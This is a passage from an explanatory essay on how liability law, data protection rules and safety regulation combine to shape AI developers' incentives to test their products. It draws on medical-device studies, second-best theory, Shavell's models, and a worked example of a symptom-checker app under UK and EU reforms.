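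Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing implants cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure does not fully account for the injuries some of those implants would have caused, so it does not show whether patients were better or worse off.

A company that supplies one AI model to thousands of apps is in a similar position to DuPont's. Suppose it earns £30,000 a year from the symptom app and expects to pay £100,000 a year to the app's injured users. It could raise its price, but if it cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, it has to charge them all more or stop supplying medical apps. Galasso and Luo expect this problem where suppliers are large, their customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and the risks are hard to predict. They name AI as a likely case.

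Unlike DuPont, which could do little to make a jaw joint safer, the supplier of an AI model can often reduce an app's errors by retraining the model. Exempting AI suppliers from liability, as Congress exempted polymer makers, would remove one reason for them to do so.

### Studies that counted injuries

Limits on liability have sometimes been associated with fewer deaths. Viscusi cites work by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who compared US states that limited liability between 1981 and 2000 with states that did not. They estimated that the reforms led to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths. One possible reason is that liability raises the price of things that save lives, such as medicines and doctors' time. But Rubin and Shepherd counted all accidental deaths except those involving motor vehicles, many of which have nothing to do with defective products, and states chose when to reform. One type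 of reform, which let courts take account of what a victim's insurance had already paid, was associated with more deaths.

Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied medical device companies that patients had sued. The figures here come from their 2024 draft, which covers 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending mass lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. Rivals that made the same type cut back about half as much. New products returned to their earlier rate from about the second year after the lawsuits ended, and the companies' other product lines did not suffer.

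The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and applications stayed low throughout both short and long cases. This suggests the companies were waiting for the case to end, not just taking time to design something safer. People in the industry told the researchers that companies worried a redesign could be used against them in court. The symptom app's developer might have the same worry about an update.

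Companies filed more safety-related patents while the lawsuits were under way. The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits led to fewer reports of death and injury than earlier ones, but the researchers did not know how many patients used each device. A device that doctors avoid will produce fewer reports even if it is dangerous.

They also found a rare test of whether liability depends on public information. From 1999 to 2019, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, let some manufacturers report problems to an unpublished database. The database received 5.8 million reports, and few people outside the agency knew it existed. Lawsuits became more likely as public reports increased, but additional hidden reports made no difference. This supports treating incident reporting and liability as complements.

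### What happened when regulation fell and liability rose

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) comes closest to measuring how two areas of law interact. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. In the 1990s, makers of moderate-risk devices such as ventilator tubing usually needed FDA clearance before selling them, and that clearance gave them substantial protection in court. When the FDA moved some of these devices to the lowest class, their makers no longer needed clearance but lost that protection.

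Rogers compared the deregulated devices with similar ones that stayed in their class and with others that the FDA deregulated much later. Reported hospitalisations fell by 61–71%, and inventors became about twice as likely to file a patent emphasising safety.

Two other groups of devices help show why. In 2015 the FDA deregulated more moderate-risk devices, but by then their makers had no legal protection to lose. It also moved some high-risk devices to the moderate-risk class, where their makers kept their legal protection.

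| Change | Checks before sale | Liability | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to low class, 1990s | Mostly removed | Rose | Hospitalisations fell by 61–71% |
| Moderate to low class, 2015 | Mostly removed | Unchanged | No detectable change |
| High to moderate class | Loosened | Little changed | No consistent change, but hospitalisations may have risen |

Injuries fell clearly only where liability rose. They also fell less at small companies, and a larger share of the claims against those companies ended in bankruptcy. Shavell's theory predicts this for companies too poor to pay damages, which is a reason to expect liability to improve safety less when the developer is a start-up.

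The table lacks a fourth group, in which liability rose and the checks stayed in place. Without it, nobody can tell whether the checks would have made liability more or less effective. In 2008, a Supreme Court ruling reduced liability but left the checks in place. It shielded devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from many claims. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over those devices dropped, but they studied the ruling's effect on new products, not on injuries.

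Rogers's figures have other weaknesses. The FDA chose devices that it considered fairly safe, so the results may not apply to dangerous ones. Most of the figures are counts of reports, not adjusted for how much the devices were used, although the pattern was similar for 15 types of device with data on use. Companies might also have reported fewer injuries because they were more afraid of lawsuits. Rogers thinks this unlikely, partly because reports did not fall after the 2015 change. But that change did not increase liability, so this evidence cannot rule out an effect of liability on reporting.

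### Data protection

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps to leave and halved the number of new ones in the following quarters. They also estimated that it reduced the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third, before counting any gain in privacy. Privacy improved somewhat because apps became less intrusive, according to the NBER's research summary, *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*.

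Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had probably overestimated how many apps left because of the GDPR. The study had no comparison group of apps that the GDPR did not affect, so it could not separate the law's effect from that of other events in the store at the time, such as a clear-out of old apps.

Even an accurate count of apps would be weak evidence about safety. If a third of symptom checkers disappeared, the effect on patients' safety would depend on whether careless or careful developers had left. Janßen and colleagues did not test how well the apps worked.

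Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computing than they otherwise would have. A law against keeping unnecessary data should reduce storage, but the researchers could not see what the companies had stopped storing. It could have been old marketing lists, which can be deleted to protect people's privacy without reducing safety, or records like the symptom app's conversations, whose deletion could hide a fault.

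Sasha Romanosky and colleagues measured harm directly in a study of US state laws that require companies to tell people about data breaches. They compared states before and after adopting these laws, from 2002 to 2009, and found that the laws reduced identity theft by about 6%. Companies may have improved their security to avoid embarrassing announcements, or people may have protected themselves once they knew about a breach. The study could not fully separate these two effects, and only the first involves companies making their systems safer.

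None of these researchers counted tests, useful logs or fixes. Miller and Tucker came closer by recording whether hospitals bought electronic record systems, and the studies of New York's hiring law counted published audits. We can still only guess how data protection law affects the cost of testing an AI system, an effect that matters a great deal in the app example.

### AI companies after lawsuits

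AI companies have changed their products soon after people sued them. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company announced new protections for young users around the same time, and a year later it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT the following month.

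It is harder to show that the lawsuits caused these changes. Three weeks before the parents sued, OpenAI said it was working on better ways for ChatGPT to detect distress. Character.AI announced its ban after US regulators opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and California passed a law on them. In explaining the ban, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters that October, after a news investigation and a senator's inquiry into how its chatbots talked to children. This suggests that publicity and political pressure can produce much the same change.

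The lawsuits probably contributed, if only because they created some of that publicity. To measure their effect, a researcher would need to compare the companies with similar ones that nobody had sued, or find internal documents showing why managers acted when they did. Some of those documents may come out in court.

It is also unclear how much safer the changes made users. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an update had cut by 65–80% the share of ChatGPT's answers in sensitive mental health conversations that fell short of the company's standards. Developers rarely publish such measurements, but OpenAI set the standards and measured the results itself, and better answers in tests do not show how many injuries the update prevented.

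Companies' disclosures to investors are even weaker evidence. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Most of these companies use AI but do not develop it. They also have a legal reason to list risks even if they do nothing about them, because investors can sue a company that hid one.

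Surveys have a similar problem. In a 2025 survey by the accounting firm EY, almost all of the 975 senior executives said their companies had lost money because of AI risks. EY counted breaches of regulations together with problems such as biased outputs, so its figures cannot be used to estimate *q*. They also don't show whether the losses led anyone to test more.

### What carries over to AI

Three of the findings probably apply to AI because they do not depend on anything specific to medical devices. People rarely sue over harm they have not heard about. A company that cannot pay damages has less reason to be careful. A supplier that earns little from a risky use may abandon it when liability rises.

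The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. Rogers's fall of 61–71% is only by coincidence close to the fall from 20 injuries to 8 in the symptom app example. American juries can award very large sums, sometimes to punish the defendant, while English and most European courts award much less. A developer can update an app overnight, which a surgeon cannot do with an implant. Patents are also a poor guide to software safety, because a developer can fix a dangerous fault without inventing anything.

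The age of a technology may matter too. Rogers found that deregulated devices did better the longer their type had existed, since companies and regulators already knew how it tended to fail. For devices moved from the moderate to the low class, the estimated effect on the share of serious injuries became favourable only when the type was about 63 years old. Chatbots that give medical advice have existed for only a few years, so the results are a poor argument for replacing checks on them with liability.

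The biggest gap in the evidence concerns how reforms combine. In the first example of two reforms to the app's rules, neither reform alone made the safety work worthwhile, but the two together did. A researcher who studied either one alone would correctly report no effect, and anyone who added the two results would wrongly expect the package to have no effect. When two reforms each prevent the same injuries, adding their separate effects counts those injuries twice and overstates the package's value.

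To detect either mistake, researchers would need to compare developers affected by one reform, by the other, by both and by neither. The timing of the European reforms might allow part of this comparison. An app could face new liability rules in Germany before the GDPR is amended, and looser data rules but old liability rules in England. In an EU country that is late with its product liability law, it could for a time face neither reform. But many developers sell the same version everywhere, so a reform in one country can change the app in all of them. Researchers would also need to know how many people used each app and how many it injured, which is hard to find out without mandatory incident reporting.

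## Judging a package of reforms as a whole

Since nobody has measured how these reforms work in combination, anyone judging a package has to estimate its joint effect from its provisions. One way to do this has five steps:

1. List every provision that the package changes, with the date on which each change takes effect.
2. Mark whether each change alters the cost of safety work, the harm that the work avoids, or *q*, the share of harm paid. Some changes alter more than one of these, and many alter none.
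3. Work out what the developer would do if only one reform took effect, and repeat this for each reform.
4. Work out what it would do under all of them.
5. Vary the figures to see which ones the answer depends on.

Changes in the harm avoided are easy to overlook. If a law lets more surgeries use the symptom app and the app gains 50% more users, the same £300,000 of safety work prevents £900,000 of harm a year instead of £600,000. The break-even *q* then falls from 0.5 to about 0.33, even though the law doesn't make testing cheaper or claims easier to win.

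Comparing steps 3 and 4 shows whether two reforms are complements or substitutes. They are complements if together they prevent more injuries than the sum of what each prevents alone, and substitutes if they prevent fewer.

### Four combinations of data and liability law

Suppose loose data rules let hospitals give the developer coded patient records, so the safety work costs £300,000 a year. Under strict rules, the developer must recruit patients and get each one's consent, which raises the cost to £550,000. The work prevents £600,000 of harm either way. This saves the developer £120,000 in compensation if liability is weak (*q* = 0.2) and £360,000 if it is strong (*q* = 0.6).

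| | Weak liability | Strong liability |
|---|---|---|
| Strict data rules | Loses £430,000 by testing | Loses £190,000 by testing |
| Loose data rules | Loses £180,000 by testing | Gains £60,000 by testing |

The developer does the safety work only if data rules are loose and liability is strong. If a country starts with strict data rules and weak liability, loosening the rules or strengthening liability alone prevents no injuries, but doing both prevents 12 a year.

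Suppose the law that loosens the data rules also weakens patients' rights to see their records and to have decisions explained. Three of the 12 patients who would have won their claims never find out enough to sue, so *q* falls from 0.6 to 0.45. The safety work now saves the developer only £270,000 but costs £300,000, so the developer stops testing.

Patients would then be worse off than under strong liability with strict data rules. The app would injure 20 of them a year in both cases, but they would receive £150,000 less in compensation and have less privacy. Legislators could avoid this by passing the provisions on hospital records and dropping the ones on patients' rights.

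### When the result changes

The result depends on a few figures, and fairly small changes to some of them reverse it.

| Change to the example | What happens |
|---|---|
| The work costs less than £360,000 under strict data rules | Strong liability is enough on its own |
| The work costs less than £120,000 under loose data rules | Loose data rules are enough on their own |
| Strong liability raises *q* only to 0.45 | The developer doesn't test even with both reforms |
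| The lost rights lower *q* only to 0.55 | The developer keeps testing |
| The work costs £250,000 under loose data rules | The developer keeps testing despite the lost rights |
| Courts treat the tested app as safe, so the developer owes nothing for the remaining injuries | Strong liability is enough on its own, and the lost rights do not stop the testing |

The last row matters most because it depends on how judges apply the test for a defect, which no data reform affects. If testing removes all the developer's liability, it saves £600,000 when *q* is 0.6, which is more than the £550,000 the work costs under strict data rules.

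The example also treats safety work as all or nothing. Suppose instead that basic tests prevent four injuries and cost £70,000 under loose data rules or £110,000 under strict ones. Thorough tests prevent another eight and cost a further £230,000 or £440,000. Strong liability alone leads the developer to run the basic tests, because they save it £120,000. Both reforms together lead it to run all the tests. If patients also lose their rights, the developer goes back to the basic tests, and the package prevents no more injuries than the liability reform would alone.

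These calculations predict what the developer will do, but a package that leads it to test is not necessarily good. Loose data rules save the developer £250,000, and part of that saving may come from patients losing privacy. With both reforms in place and patients' rights intact, the safety work yields a net benefit of £300,000 a year. If people value the lost privacy at more than that, the package does more harm than good.

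### The theory of partial reform

The loss of these rights is an example of the problem of second best. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, moving the others closer to their ideal may not improve the outcome. Suppose patients' rights to information cost companies more than they are worth as protection for privacy. Abolishing them would be an improvement if developers always paid for all the harm they caused. But developers don't, and the rights help to keep *q* up, so abolishing them can cause injuries.

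*Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) restates an example from the original article on the theory. A country makes one good and imports two others. It cannot remove its tariff on one import, say coffee, so people buy too little coffee. The best policy for the other import depends on how people use it. If they use it with coffee, like coffee filters, the country should subsidise it, because cheaper filters lead people to buy more coffee. If they use it with the home-made good, the country should tax it more heavily than coffee. If it is a substitute for both, the best tariff is between zero and the rate on coffee. Removing the tariff on the second import would be right if coffee were untaxed, but it is not the best policy in any of these three cases.

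Critics replied that the theorem does not matter where two parts of an economy have no effect on each other. Lipsey agreed, but knew of few cases, if any, where anyone had shown this. Such cases are easier to find in law. The EU's proposals on cookie banners have almost no effect on whether a symptom app misses an illness, so someone judging the app's safety can ignore them. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, argues that the theorem applies well beyond economic policy.

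Lipsey doubted that anyone could calculate the best policy for a whole economy. He recommended looking for improvements in specific situations, using models, evidence and a good deal of judgement. Working through the provisions for one product is an attempt to follow this advice.

### When liability and safety rules work better together

Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem does not show which laws are complements. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) answers this for liability and mandatory safety standards. In his model, companies know how much harm they could do, but may escape liability because nobody sues them or they lack the money to pay. A regulator can make every company take care, but has to set the same standard for all because it does not know which ones are dangerous.

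An earlier version, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), includes a numerical example in which each company could cause an accident costing between $10,000 and $100,000. A regulator acting alone should require each company to spend $86.12 on care, but if victims can also sue, the best standard depends on how well liability works.

| Chance that a victim sues | Company's assets | Best mandatory spending on care |
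|---|---|---|
| 90% | $80,000 | $70 |
| 65% | $70,000 | $76 |
| 50% | $60,000 | $86.12 |

When liability works well, the safety standard can be lower because the more dangerous companies choose to spend more on safety than the standard requires. When liability is at its weakest, no company does this, so liability adds nothing to the standard. A legislator can therefore relax a mandatory test when liability becomes stronger, but not when most victims never sue.

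Shavell's companion article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), gives four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. The symptom app's developer knows more about its risks than a regulator does, which favours liability. But many patients will never suspect the app and so won't sue, which is a reason to require tests as well.

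Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a different reason to combine the two. Even if every victim sues and every company can pay, a company may not know how much care a court will demand in a negligence case. In their working paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) express the company's expected cost as

cost of care + (chance that a court finds it careless × expected harm)

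More care reduces both the harm and the company's chance of losing in court. The company may take too little care or too much, depending on how strongly extra care lowers its chance of losing.

Suppose the app's developer spends £300,000 on safety, £400,000 of harm remains, and there is a 50% chance that a court will find the developer careless. Its expected cost is £500,000. Cutting safety spending by £60,000 would cause another £80,000 of harm, so the cut would leave society worse off. But if the legal standard is so vague that the cut raises the chance of losing in court only to 52%, the developer's expected cost falls to about £490,000, and it makes the cut. If the standard is clearer and the cut raises that chance to 75%, its expected cost rises to £600,000, and it keeps spending.

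A clear standard can also lead to waste. If spending another £40,000 would prevent only £30,000 of harm but reduce the developer's chance of losing from 50% to 30%, the developer would spend it, because its expected cost would fall to £451,000.

A mandatory minimum helps when companies would otherwise take too little care, and makes matters worse when they take too much. Kolstad and colleagues found that too little care is more likely when the legal standard is very uncertain, when extra care is expensive, or when companies expect courts to be lenient. They also concluded that the minimum should normally be below the ideal level of care, because a company that expects courts to demand at least the minimum, and perhaps more, will take more care than the minimum requires. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later completed the argument in a comment on the article.

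AI developers face all three of these conditions to some degree. Courts have decided few cases about AI harm, and strict data rules make testing expensive. Kolstad and colleagues' model therefore suggests that safety rules and negligence liability are complements for AI now, but may become less so as judges clarify what a careful developer does. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* adds that a combination may also be best when victims can affect their own risk and money cannot fully compensate them, as with death or serious injury.

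### The UK package

The main provisions of the 2025 data reform and the Law Commission's liability proposals affect the app as follows.

| Provision | Effect for the symptom app | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Easier reuse of data for research | Cuts the cost of safety work | In force |
| More freedom to automate decisions | Little, because the app uses health data | In force |
| Limits on searches for access requests | May lower *q* slightly | In force |
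| Duty to handle data complaints | May reveal faults, which increases the harm avoided | In force |
| Software counts as a product | Raises *q* | Proposed |
| Presumption of defect in exceptionally difficult cases | Raises *q* | Proposed |
| Online marketplaces become liable | Raises the share patients recover if the developer is abroad or cannot pay | Proposed |

Suppose the data reform cuts the cost of safety work only from £300,000 to £250,000, because it keeps several limits on the use of hospital records. For the downloaded app, *q* is again 0.2 under negligence, where a careful developer owes nothing, and 0.55 under the proposed strict liability.

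| Reforms in force | Developer's yearly cost without safety work | Developer's yearly cost with safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | £200,000 | £300,000 |
| Data reform only | £200,000 | £250,000 |
| Liability reform only | £550,000 | £520,000 |
| Both | £550,000 | £470,000 |

The liability reform alone makes the safety work worthwhile for the developer, but only by £30,000. The data reform raises that margin to £80,000, so it would matter most if the liability reform turned out weaker than expected. If *q* rose only to 0.45, the developer would do the safety work with both reforms but not with the liability reform alone. With both reforms in place, the limits on access requests would stop the work only if they reduced *q* below about 0.42, which is unlikely because they mostly repeat the regulator's earlier guidance.

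The order of the reforms is a bigger problem. Great Britain now has the data reform alone, and in the example the developer still does not test. Each year without the liability reform, there are 12 injuries that the full package would have prevented.

The result is worse for software that shortlists job applicants. Employers can now automate more of these decisions, so more people may miss out on jobs because of the software's errors. Product liability does not cover a lost job opportunity, and the Law Commission's proposals would not change that. Unless the government strengthens equality law or its enforcement, the package expands the use of this software without giving its developer much more reason to test it.

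### The EU package

The EU is strengthening liability while delaying some of its safety rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's testing, logging, risk management and other duties for high-risk systems. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that sort CVs or keep road traffic safe, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The symptom app will usually be in the second group.

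The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That is a fair argument, because a duty that nobody knows how to meet can raise costs without making anyone safer. But the new product liability directive's start date did not change, so strict liability for software starts on 9 December 2026, nearly 20 months before the AI Act's duties apply to the app.

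| Provision | Effect for the symptom app | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for software, with disclosure and presumptions | Raises *q* | From 9 December 2026, where national law is ready |
| High-risk duties under the AI Act | Compel some safety work and raise *q* | From 2 August 2028 |
| Exemption for systems already on sale | Removes those effects and can discourage redesign | Lasts until the design changes significantly |
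| Wider permission to use sensitive data to find bias | Cuts the cost of comparing groups | In force |
| Real-world tests of AI in medical devices and similar products | Cuts the cost of safety work | In force, subject to safeguards |
| GDPR changes on pseudonymised data | Would cut the cost of safety work | Not yet law |

The regulation also strengthens supervision of chatbots built by the company that made the underlying model. It lets the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, inspect such a company and order it to keep data and documents. That could preserve logs the company would otherwise delete, although the AI Office can use what it collects only to enforce the AI Act.

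### Strict liability without the safety rules

The delay weakens the directive's presumption that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule. Once the AI Act's logging duty applies to the app, a patient could argue that the presumption applies if the app kept no useful logs. Until then, the developer has broken no duty under that part of the Act, so the patient has to prove the defect in another way.

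Patients still have the directive's other presumptions. They can also rely on medical device rules, which already require manufacturers to manage risks. The gap is wider for AI that can injure people but isn't covered by similar rules.

For many products the gap will last much longer than 20 months. Under the regulation, the high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on sale before they start, unless its design changes significantly after that date. This exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, including copies sold later. If the developer releases the app in January 2027, the duties may never apply to it, although patients can bring claims over it until 2037. The one exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. These could include an app sold to public hospitals.

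Suppose 12 of the 20 injured patients would win if the AI Act's duties applied, making *q* 0.6, and two of those 12 could prove a defect only by showing a breach of those duties.

| Law in force | *q* | Cost of safety work | Compensation it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old liability law | 0.2 | £300,000 | £120,000 |
| New directive and AI Act duties | 0.6 | £300,000 | £360,000 |
| New directive without the duties | 0.5 | £300,000 | £300,000 |
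| New directive without the duties, plus GDPR changes | 0.5 | £250,000 | £300,000 |

Without the duties, the developer only breaks even, and it would skip the work if a third patient depended on those duties. If the GDPR changes made testing £50,000 cheaper, they would offset the delay, but only once they became law.

The exemption can also discourage the developer from fixing the app. Suppose a new danger appears in 2029, and redesigning the app would save the developer £60,000 a year, net of the cost of the work. If the redesign brought the app under the AI Act and the extra paperwork cost £80,000 a year, the developer would leave the danger in place. The exemption should not discourage small fixes, because only a significant change to the design ends it. But the developer may still hesitate to retrain the app if it cannot tell whether retraining counts as a significant change.

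### Companies that sell in both markets

Courts normally apply the liability law of the country where the injured person lives, as long as the product was on sale there. A developer that sells in both the UK and the EU therefore adds up what it expects to pay in each country, rather than considering only the stricter law, and compares the total with the cost of safety work.

If all the app's users lived in Germany, the safety work would save the developer £360,000 a year under the new directive. If they all lived in England, it would save £200,000 under negligence law. The work costs £300,000, so it pays for itself only if at least five-eighths of the users live in Germany. Northern Ireland, where the EU's liability rules apply, has about 3% of the UK's population. For an app sold only in the UK, those rules would raise the saving from £200,000 to about £205,000, which is far too little to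 change the developer's decision.

A developer with enough German users will test its system for their sake, and English users will get the safer version too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the "Brussels effect". When this happens, a stricter UK liability law would compensate more English patients but might not prevent many more injuries. It would improve safety most at companies that sell mainly in the UK.

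This spillover applies to safety work that the developer pays for once, such as testing and retraining, but not to work that costs money for every user. The developer can have nurses check the app's advice in Germany but not in England, and can keep logs for different periods in different countries. A company may also decide not to sell in the stricter market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its new multimodal AI models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of the unpredictable regulatory environment there.

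For data, the looser law can matter more than the stricter one. A British developer could test the app on English hospital records for £300,000, fix it, and sell the improved version in Germany. It would then benefit from England's cheaper testing and face Germany's stronger liability, even if neither country had both. But a company based in the EU has to follow the GDPR wherever it processes the data, and tests on English patients may miss errors that affect groups who are rare in England.

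### Common errors

The most common error is to count statutes instead of provisions. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists 11 changes that Regulation 2026/1744 made to the AI Act. Some loosen the Act, such as a delay and a weaker duty to train staff, while others tighten it, such as two new bans and new powers for the AI Office. The guide therefore calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary. Counting the regulation as one loosening would also miss its permission to use sensitive data to find bias, which loosens data protection but makes discrimination easier to find.

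Double counting can also distort estimates of *q*. Suppose four of 20 injured patients would win under the old law. A right to disclosure alone would raise that to eight, and a presumption of defect alone to nine. Adding both increases to the original four gives 13 winners, but if many of the same patients would win with either provision, the true number might be ten. In that case, *q* would be 0.5 instead of 0.65, and testing would bring no gain instead of a clear one.

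People also assume that every burden on companies is worth removing. Lipsey found that even graduate students trained in economic theory typically advise removing a tax that distorts a market, without asking what else it affects. People can easily make the same mistake with data protection law, because the cost of answering an access request is much easier to see than the injuries it helps to prevent.

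Finally, each kind of harm needs its own calculation, because *q* can differ greatly between harms. The directive could raise *q* to 0.6 for patients whom the app injures and leave it at 0.05 for those who only receive a worse service because of their ethnicity. The developer would then have a reason to reduce injuries overall but little reason to close the gap in service between ethnic groups.
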